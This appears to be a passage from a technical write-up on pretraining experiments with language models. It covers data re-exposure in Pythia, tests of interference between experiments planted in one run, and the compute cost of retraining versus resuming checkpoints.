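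Standard Pythia's training ended before a full pass over the data, so a count over the whole corpus can overstate exposure by about 11%. The deduplicated models saw about 45% of the text a second time. Reshuffling determined which documents they saw again first, which creates a natural experiment. At step 120,000, a researcher can compare documents the models have seen twice with documents they have seen only once, and the two groups should otherwise be alike. This comparison has to track documents rather than training sequences, because the reshuffle also divides the text into different sequences.

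### Interference and cost

Planting several experiments in one run saves computing time, but one experiment may affect the outcome of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by taking a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, training it briefly with about 1% of the data replaced by text from one experiment, and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They repeated this for each experiment and once for all of them together. They found no significant interference between the experiments, although the method didn't suit the one on word-for-word completion. The method did detect known links between benchmarks. For example, training on answers to ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

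Wei and colleagues checked more directly, with three extra 1B models, each trained with only one kind of insertion. Memorisation in these models matched that in the model trained with all the insertions. Both checks are reassuring about behaviour, but activations could still shift in ways that don't affect the measured outcomes. A probing study could repeat the short test with the probe's score as the outcome. Experiments on similar properties, such as two kinds of agreement, are the most likely to interfere with each other and should go in separate runs.

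Fully retraining even a small model takes a lot of compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1B run took 2,880 GPU-hours and covered only a twentieth as many tokens as AI2's. At the same speed, resuming a checkpoint for 5,000 steps takes about 144 GPU-hours, or 288 with an unaltered rerun. This is enough to measure how a model represents new words after a few dozen exposures, but not to study how it first learns part of speech, because the resumed model has already learned it. Studying that requires starting the altered run from step 0. A 410M Pythia model stopped at step 10,000 would need less compute, roughly 180 GPU-hours for each version of the text.
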